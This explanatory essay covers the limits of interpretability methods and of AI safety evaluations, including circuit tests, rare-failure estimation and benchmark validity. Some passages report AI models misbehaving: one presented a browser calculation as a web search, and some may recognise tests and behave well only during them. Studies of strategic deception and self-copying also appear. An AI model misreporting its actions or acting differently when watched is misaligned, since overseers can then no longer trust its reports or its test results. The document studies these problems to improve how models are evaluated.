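Either set of credits can mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if an input changed. Integrated gradients gives *x*₂ no credit, but lowering *x*₂ from 3 to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Shapley–Shubik gives *x*₂ half the credit, but a small change to *x*₂ would have no effect.

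### When complete credits are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is very general. For example, suppose a bank scores loan applicants on a single number *x*, and an applicant whose *x* is 1 wants to know whether raising it would help. Model A's score equals *x*. Model B's score rises twice as fast, reaches 1.5 at *x* = 0.75, then falls to 1 at *x* = 1 and keeps falling. Both models give 0 at the reference input of 0 and 1 at the applicant's input. Every complete method must therefore give *x* a credit of 1 in both, even though raising *x* would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B.

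With several inputs, completeness determines only the total credit, so the theorem also assumes linearity. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method related to Shapley–Shubik.

Suppose a user looks at the credits and decides whether a model has some behaviour near the real input. Sensitivity is the probability of saying yes when the model has the behaviour, and specificity is the probability of saying no when it has a contrasting one. Both are worst cases, calculated for whichever model is hardest to judge. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear method,

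specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule for reading the credits can guarantee anything better.

The proof generalises the example of the two loan models. The credits depend partly on what the model does far from the real input, so changing the model there can produce any credit without affecting its behaviour nearby. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, as ordinary neural networks are. It doesn't apply to purely linear models, whose credits do reveal how they behave.

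A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often the methods fail on networks trained in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the credits to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, although they aren't complete. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

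The researchers recommend deciding exactly what to ask, then testing the model directly by changing the input and running it again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the inputs, and somebody wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in one input can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five runs would have a 92% chance of detecting this. With ten inputs changing together, it would take about 20,000 runs, so direct testing can require a lot of computation.

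Another recent impossibility result concerns rankings of inputs instead of credits that add up. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are correlated. For example, if a dataset gives people's height in both centimetres and inches, one accurate model may rely on the centimetres and another on the inches. The proof has a computer-checkable version, which is good evidence that the result follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit a particular dataset.

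### Faithful and complete circuits

The credits in an explanation can add up simply because of how they are defined. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes one such exact decomposition as "an accounting identity" that doesn't test faithfulness. Researchers who study circuits, the subsets of a model's components said to produce a behaviour, use tests that a proposed explanation can fail.

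*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model, predicts the name that completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". The paper identifies a circuit of 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others turn attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

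To test the circuit, they knocked out all the other heads. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names, so it no longer carried information about which name was repeated. They measured performance, *F*, by how much more strongly the model favoured the right name than the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. If *M* is the whole model and *C* is the circuit,

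faithfulness gap = |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|.

The whole model scored 3.56, and the gap was 0.46, or 13%.

A faithful circuit can miss a component that does the same job as one of its own. Suppose a model has two interchangeable components, A and B, and gets the answer right if either works. Performance is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone proposes that the circuit is A alone.

| Component knocked out | Whole model | Circuit with only A | Difference |
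|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The faithfulness gap is 0, but the explanation has missed B. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit complete if it still matches the model after they knock out the same components from both. For every set *K* of components in the circuit,

incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. The circuit with only A has an incompleteness of 1 when *K* is A. A circuit with both A and B has an incompleteness of 0 for every *K*.

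GPT-2 small has something like component B. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They included eight of these backup heads in their circuit. They couldn't test every *K*, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Knocking out random subsets, or every head of one type, produced only small differences. But when they searched for the worst case by adding one component to *K* at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, so the circuit is incomplete by their own definition.

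They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored it. Knocking out random subsets showed that it was less complete than the larger circuit, although the worst cases were about equally bad for both.

Completeness in this sense also depends on which components the researchers consider. Wang and colleagues looked for attention heads and left the model's other main components, its MLP layers, running throughout. In a separate test, the model could not do the task when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first. A circuit of heads could therefore pass every completeness test without explaining what the MLP layers contribute. The whole model is also a perfectly complete circuit, because it always matches itself, so the researchers used a third criterion, minimality, which requires every component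 to make a difference in at least one test.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to find components like B without searching through so many subsets. It combines two kinds of intervention. Noising starts from a normal run and corrupts one component. This reveals components that are all needed but misses A and B, because either is enough without the other. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one component, which reveals A and B but misses components that work only together. Using both also helps to identify components whose contributions add together.

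### What the scores of attribution graphs leave out

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for explaining a model's output on a single prompt. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of the model's MLP layers. They then draw an attribution graph, which links the words in the prompt to features and the features to the output. For example, when a small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph includes features for the word "Digital" that promote features for writing a D.

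The transcoder makes mistakes. When the largest one for this small model replaced the MLP layers, the most likely next word stayed the same for only 50% of test prompts. The researchers therefore add error nodes to the graph, which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. The corrected version always matches the model's output on that prompt, but only because the error nodes make it match. Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on them:

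- The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that come from features or words instead of error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that goes all the way back to the words in the prompt.

Suppose a word activates one feature, that feature activates another, and the second produces the output. At each of the three steps, 80% of the input comes from the previous step and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, because the errors accumulate along the chain.

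On one real prompt, a graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph from an older design, with a separate transcoder for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The older design tends to have longer chains, which give errors more chances to enter. On another prompt, its chains averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the newer design.

The shorter chains may also hide steps that the model takes. In one example, the older design shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforcing each other. The newer design combines repeated steps, so its graph omits this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does work this way, the newer graph misrepresents it.

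A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts and count the nodes they remove as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, they report these results:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can study 55 nodes more easily than 236, so a reader may understand less from a more complete graph. The paper's simplified diagrams contain even less than the graphs, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score them because the diagrams often leave out necessary but "boring" parts.

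The completeness score covers only the kinds of influence that the graph can show, so a graph could score 1 and still leave out something that matters. The method takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, and doesn't explain why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose B because a feature marked B as the correct answer, but not how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers say that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

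The graphs also show only active features, but a model may do something because a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. Explaining why the model invents an answer may require knowing why those features stayed off. Large errors do lower the score. When a user disguised a request for malware with strange spelling, nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes.

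To test separately whether the graphs describe the model's real mechanisms, the researchers changed features in the model and checked whether the effects matched the graphs' predictions. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When the researchers made the same change to the model and to the version used to build the graph, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

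### How the method of removal changes the score

To test a circuit, researchers must choose what to substitute for the outputs of the components they knock out. Suppose a later component produces the right name only if its inputs add up to at least 6. Component A, in the circuit, supplies 1 when it finds the name. Component D, outside the circuit, supplies 5 on every sentence. The circuit fails if the researchers replace D's output with 0, because the total is then 1, but it works perfectly if they use D's average of 5, which keeps the total at 6. Both results are useful, because D is necessary for the task but carries no information about which name is right. Wang and colleagues chose averages over zeros partly for this reason.

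*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six choices of this kind, including whether to remove components or the connections between them, what to replace them with, and whether to do so at every word. No two of the earlier studies it compares made all the same choices. Ameisen and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in method. The 87% of performance that the GPT-2 circuit preserved is therefore hard to compare with figures from studies that used different methods.

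The recent paper *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* studies how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin, a measure of how clearly it favours the right label. A circuit of 189 heads did better than the whole model. For rare words used as labels, the larger circuit's result was 1.26 when the researchers replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with outputs from other prompts, and 1.62 when they used average outputs instead.

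The faithfulness gap measures any difference from the model, so outperforming the model counts against a circuit. When the labels were symbols, the larger circuit had a wider gap than the smaller one. A circuit that outperforms the model has probably left out something that normally lowers the model's performance, and an explanation of the model's behaviour should include that too.

The choice of prompts also affects which circuit is found and how well it scores. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits for the same name task in GPT-2 and found that their faithfulness scores changed when the sentences were passive or mentioned a third person. *Certified Circuits* (2026) says that finding a circuit with different but equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a method with stability guarantees. *A Circuit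 for In-Context Learning* treats performance on new prompts as a second sense of completeness, and tests whether its heads still perform the same function on prompts the researchers didn't use to choose them.

### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Even if everyone agreed on a test, several explanations might pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed causal tests, which check whether changing the network's internal activity has the effects that the algorithm predicts.

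Different algorithms can give the same answers. For example, the logical function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. They agree on all four possible inputs, so the outputs alone can't show which one a network uses. Their intermediate steps differ, but the results of Méloux and colleagues suggest that examining the network's internal activity won't always identify the algorithm either, because more than one can match the same activity.

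Some of these explanations are compatible. If a network contains two interchangeable circuits, both are real, and a complete explanation should include both. The problem is more serious when two different algorithms fit the same part of the network, because someone who knows only one may make wrong predictions about cases the tests didn't cover. The networks were tiny, and a large language model has far too many possible circuits to list, so it is hard to know how common the problem is there.

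### What an incomplete explanation is good for

Supporters of circuits can reply that faithfulness is a demanding test. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) points out that circuits often include less than 5% of a model's connections, so the test corrupts nearly all the connections. If the model still answers "Mary", that is strong evidence that the uncorrupted connections can perform most of the computation under those conditions, even if other parts of the model could too.

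A partial explanation can also make correct predictions. Wang and colleagues knew that their circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name. In one example, they added that Mary had a good day, just before John gives away some milk. GPT-2 small then favoured the wrong name (John in this example) 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. They concede that somebody could have found these examples without the circuit.

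Ameisen and colleagues likewise treat their graphs as a source of hypotheses to test. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the total. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became that of 9 + 9, which supports the idea that the paths are separate. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, the answer was 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, so the explanation is incomplete.

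How much an omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. Knowing that GPT-2 detects repeated names was enough to predict some of its mistakes. But someone who wanted to stop GPT-2 from copying names, and knew only about the three name movers, would have switched them off and found that the model still did the task almost as well.

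## Safety scores and the claim that a model is safe

Tests can be incomplete in the same way as explanations. A safe model should refuse to help with crimes, treat people fairly, protect private information and keep doing so over billions of conversations. Developers use scores on safety benchmarks to support the claim that a model is safe. The scores could be inadequate evidence for this claim because the benchmarks measure something else, or because they contain too few prompts to reveal rare failures.

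### Safety tests that disagree

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks that measure the same concept rank models more alike than benchmarks that measure different concepts. They grouped the benchmarks into four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median model, and four whose rankings depended too much on the answer format.

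The researchers calculated the rank correlation between how each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ordered the models. Capability benchmarks for the same concept consistently produced similar orderings. But among the benchmarks for refusal, for bias and for detecting unsafe content, the correlations were often close to zero or negative. A model can therefore do well on one bias test and badly on another, and a developer who reports only one can choose the test with the better score.

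Tests can be good even if they agree only weakly. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, a quick check of a newborn's health that adds up five separate signs. A baby can have a strong pulse and poor muscle tone, so the signs needn't agree, but a doctor still learns something from each one. If bias is like this, every bias test could be sound, but no single test would support the claim that a model is unbiased.

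Among the capability benchmarks, by contrast, reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as well as they agreed with one another, so the rankings give little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate qualities. The agreement may be because a generally stronger model does better on almost everything. Desai and colleagues didn't subtract this common factor.

Refusal and over-refusal were much easier to tell apart. A refusal test contains harmful requests, while an over-refusal test contains harmless ones that an overcautious model might refuse. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. Researchers created over-refusal tests to catch this, and models that did better on one kind of test tended to do worse on the other.

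Agreement between benchmarks also depends on how they are marked. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that a shared score format, such as free-form answers marked by a language model, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Similarly, one benchmark's gender-bias and racial-bias scores agreed more closely than two gender-bias scores from different benchmarks.

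### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety benchmarks seem to measure a capability rather than safety. BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias score when they release a model.

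An older study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), suggests part of the reason. It separated BBQ's ambiguous questions, like the one about the gym, from those where the passage contains the answer. Scores on the answerable questions had a correlation of 0.77 with general capability, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous ones. BBQ's creators included the answerable questions for comparison, not as a measure of bias. Desai and colleagues average the two when they calculate BBQ accuracy, so their score partly measures reading comprehension.

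Ren and colleagues ran the same check on many safety benchmarks. They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks, including GSM8K and MedQA, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated its rank correlation with each safety score. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. That is about the same as the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, which is about 0.81. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

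On a test of sycophancy, the correlation was −0.67, so more capable models tended to do worse. A likely reason for the contrast is that ETHICS tests what a model knows about right and wrong, while the sycophancy test measures how it behaves.

Two metrics for the same quality can also differ in this way. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, is a common measure of calibration. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time with a stated confidence of 90% on every answer, and another is right 60% of the time with a stated confidence of 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better), because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier scores and accuracy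 across language models, compared with 0.20 for a metric that measures only calibration.

An improvement in a safety score can be real even if the score correlates highly with capability. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better informed, however the developer achieved it. But the correlation undermines the claim that a model has become safer in some way beyond becoming more capable. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

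### What a clean result rules out

Even a benchmark that measures the right thing can miss failures that are rare. Suppose a model answers *n* test prompts without a single failure. If its probability of failing on each prompt is *p*, and the results are independent, then

probability of no failures = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A high failure rate would make a clean result very unlikely. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

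(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A billion uses at that rate would produce 300,000 failures, though the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

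The rule also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of real use. Suppose a developer tests a model only in English, but 1% of its uses are in another language, where it fails once in 100 prompts. That would be 100,000 failures in a billion uses, and no number of English tests would reveal them. The rule assumes that the tests are independent, too. If the 10,000 prompts are 100 requests, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, for which the limit is 3%. Finally, the rule counts only the failures that the grader detects.

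Developers often choose test prompts much harder than ordinary ones. A clean result is then more reassuring than the rule suggests, at least for the kinds of failure the prompts were designed to provoke.

### One prompt, many answers

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it harmfully another time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on single answers, but 63.9% with 10,000 answers per request. The single-answer scores did not show this difference between the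 two models.

The larger figures are sensitive to marking errors. If the language model that marked the answers mislabeled one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would be wrongly counted as failures. But the same marker found harmful answers to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so it mislabeled at most about one safe answer in 50,000 for that model. Marking errors therefore probably don't explain most of the 74%, unless the marker was much less accurate on Llama's answers.

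Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then gave each harmful answer less weight to correct for this. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the real model and 0.1 in the altered one. Each time it appears, it counts as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of an answer. In 500 attempts it should appear about 50 times, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, the probability in the real model. With only 500 attempts on the real model, the researchers would probably have seen no harmful answers.

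The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. Each estimate also applies to only one wording, and Angell and colleagues found that an innocuous rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

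In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the worst prompts in a small test to try to forecast how bad the worst prompts would be once a model is in use. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful answer. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. They found that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

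Suppose one test prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. If *Q* is that chance, −log₁₀ *Q* falls from 3 to 2, which is two thirds of its value. The forecast assumes the same ratio for each further tenfold increase in rarity, which gives 1.33 and then 0.89. One prompt in 10,000 would therefore have at least a 4.6% chance of a harmful answer, and one in 100,000 at least a 13% chance, although no prompt in the test had even a 4.6% chance.

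When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, but a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. They tested the method on samples up to a thousand times larger than the original, but a developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion uses would have to extrapolate to a sample a million times larger.

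The forecast also assumes that the pattern continues and that the small test contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example where the second assumption fails. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts probably contains none, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred. The other prompts may give no hint that such prompts exist.

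Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on toxic prompts from real chatbot users, measuring the probability of a reply beginning with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. They propose training models to make their failures easier to forecast, and this greatly reduced the forecasting error in a password game and a simple simulated world. By Goodhart's law, training on the forecast's error could make the forecast a worse guide to other kinds of failure. Schwarzer and Niekum checked the trained models on new prompts, but these were of the same kind as the training prompts.

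A third approach reaches rare events in stages. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how likely a model is to give an extremely long answer. She sends it random prompts, keeps the 10% that produce the longest answers, and generates variations on those. She then repeats the selection with the variations. After six rounds, she has reached events with a probability of about 0.1⁶, or one in a million, using far fewer than a million prompts.

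Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a method like this on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 prompts. But they had to define a random prompt, which they did by turning random numbers into strings of words and word fragments. The results varied substantially with how they did this, and they warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

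Researchers must also decide whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on tiny models, for events with known probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The paper's own method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more, as they might for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe.

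### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make a test resemble real use by building it from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. Before releasing GPT-5.4, the company registered predictions of how often the model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared them with the actual rates after release. Across this and earlier releases, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about 10. Before release, the replays would also have revealed a new kind of misbehaviour in which a model used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a web search.

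OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that limit could occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. People may also use a new model differently from the old one, so past conversations are an imperfect sample of future use. OpenAI therefore presents the method as a way to supplement adversarial testing, not replace it.

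### When a model recognises a test

Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. It would then be about as likely as a safe model to produce a clean result, so that result would hardly change the odds that the model is safe. The 3/*n* limit would apply only to situations that look like tests to the model.

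OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and almost 100% of examples from traditional evaluations such as SWE-bench.

These figures are good evidence that GPT-5.2 can distinguish a traditional test from real use when asked. They don't show that it would make this distinction unprompted, or that it behaves differently as a result. The traditional tests in the comparison are coding benchmarks with mostly artificial examples. Safety tests based on real conversations may be harder to recognize. A model that recognizes a test can also look less safe than it is, if it treats an obviously fictional emergency as a game.

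### Grading the evidence for loss of control

The tests discussed so far concern harmful or faulty answers. Safety claims also cover loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The evidence on this comes mostly from experiments in artificial settings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself to other computers.

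Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured the property (construct validity), covered all of it (content validity) and would hold in real use (external validity). They rated each of these "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. If the majority rated any of the three "insufficient", the study's evidence was classed as "speculative". Otherwise, the evidence for or against the property was classed as weak if most ratings were "caution" and strong if most were "reasonable".

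In an imaginary study, researchers tell a model to protect its goal at any cost, and it lies to its fictional employer. The raters might mark the study "caution" for construct validity, because the model may be following the instruction, and for content validity, because the study tests only one kind of lie. If they also marked external validity "caution", the study would make deception "weakly plausible". If they instead thought the fictional setting was too artificial to support any conclusion about real use, the lie would be only "speculative" evidence.

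No real study received a strong verdict in favour of any property, and none had high external validity. Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", including deception, for which they had seven assessments. They called self-copying "speculative" because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. "Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the danger is.

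The remaining property, situational awareness, was rated "weakly implausible", mainly because the best study found evidence against it. Stricter marking would have lowered the rating to "highly implausible", and more generous marking could have raised it to "weakly plausible". The studies covered only systems available up to mid-2025. Recognising a test is one part of situational awareness, and GPT-5.2's labels suggest that later models can do it.

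Low external validity weakens reassuring results as much as alarming ones. More realistic tests would help, but Uuk and colleagues point out that they may be impossible for the most dangerous properties, since no responsible researcher would let a model try to escape onto real computers. Researchers may therefore be unable to reach a verdict stronger than "weakly plausible" before something goes wrong.

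### Combining evidence in a safety case

Developers can reply that nobody relies on a single test. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it can combine benchmark scores, adversarial testing, replayed conversations, monitoring and limits on who may use the system. Before opening a bridge, engineers test samples of the steel, calculate the loads and inspect the finished structure, but they don't drive every possible combination of lorries across it.

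Different kinds of safety evidence can make up for gaps in one another. Adversarial tests target severe failures that are too rare to appear in replayed conversations, and replays reveal common problems that nobody thought to test for. Safeguards can also reduce the harm from failures that every test missed. If tests with no failures imply that a model will fail at most 300,000 times in a billion uses, and a separate monitor blocks 99% of those failures, at most 3,000 will get through.

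Bridge engineers have a theory that connects a steel sample to the strength of the bridge, and nobody has a comparable theory for language models. The calculation for the monitor also assumes that the monitor works as well on the model's undiscovered failures as on the failures used to test it. If the developer built both the tests and the monitor from English conversations, the tests would miss failures in other languages, and the monitor might block far fewer than 99% of them.

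## How to design an evaluation that keeps the claims apart

In a safety case, a developer must explain how the evidence supports the claim. Researchers who publish benchmarks could do the same for claims about reasoning, tutoring or medical advice, but many offer little evidence that their scores mean what readers will take them to mean.

### Common practice in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that presented language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper's authors defined the quality they wanted to measure, chose tasks, scored answers and justified their conclusions. They found that:

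- 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that answers somebody's question.

The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Just 31.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

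The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Its percentages are also approximate, because the experts' judgements varied. When two of them reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was about 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Even so, statistical testing was clearly uncommon.

Scores need a margin of error even on large tests. If a model's true score is 90%, the 95% margin of error on 1,000 questions is about 1.9 percentage points in either direction. For the difference between two such models, the margin is about 2.6 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one is better. Comparing the models question by question often narrows the margin.

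Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K:

1. Define the quality, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately. GSM8K problems need both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a designer should work out how much each contributes.
2. Measure only that quality. A model may reason correctly and then slip in its arithmetic. If it gave its answer as an expression, such as 48 + 48/2, the scoring software could do the sum.
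3. Choose tasks that represent everything the claim covers. Adding reworded versions of the GSM8K questions would show whether a model depends on the phrasing.
4. When reusing an older dataset, explain its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions. GSM8K avoids this problem because its questions were new.
5. Prepare for contamination. GSM8K's creators could have kept some questions private and added a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps to reveal whether a model has trained on the file.
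6. Use statistics to compare models. GSM8K's creators reported how much scores varied over several runs.
7. Analyse the errors. GSM8K's creators didn't, but other researchers later sorted models' mistakes into types and used these to guide improvements.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity by explaining each decision, from the definition to the final claim.

A benchmark that met all eight would be a better test of school mathematics, but it wouldn't show whether pupils who use the model learn any mathematics, because it wouldn't test the pupils.

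### Six steps from a claim to a report

A designer who cares about a larger claim can start with the claim and work back to the score:

1. Write down the claim, including the people it covers, the alternative to the system and the outcome that should change.
2. List every step between the score and the claim.
3. For each step, name a result that would refute it. Doing this before the test makes it harder to explain away a bad result.
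4. Add a baseline that ought to fail. If it scores well, the test rewards something other than the quality in the claim.
5. Measure the outcome directly on a sample.
6. Report the score and the evidence for the claim as separate results.

Small weaknesses at several steps can combine into a large one. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, suggests a heuristic for tests in which an AI agent deals with a simulated customer. If the tasks preserve 70% of what the test should measure, the simulated customer 80% and the grader 75%, then the result reflects at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% of it. Caban could not estimate the grader's share for any of the benchmark set-ups in the paper, so the formula is more useful as a reason to check every step than as a way to calculate validity.

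Caban also cites a baseline of agents that did nothing, which should have failed but passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. This can happen when the right response is to refuse a request, since an idle agent also leaves the booking unchanged. An agent that scores 50% on such tasks beats doing nothing by only 12 points. Autoencoders with random parts serve as the same kind of baseline in interpretability research.

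### A trial that tested practice and learning separately

A school that wants to know whether an AI tutor helps its students could look at their marks on practice problems. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) recorded students' practice marks and also gave them an exam without AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the experiment in detail.

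Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice:

- The control group used textbooks and notes.
- The GPT Base group could also use a chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on GPT-4.
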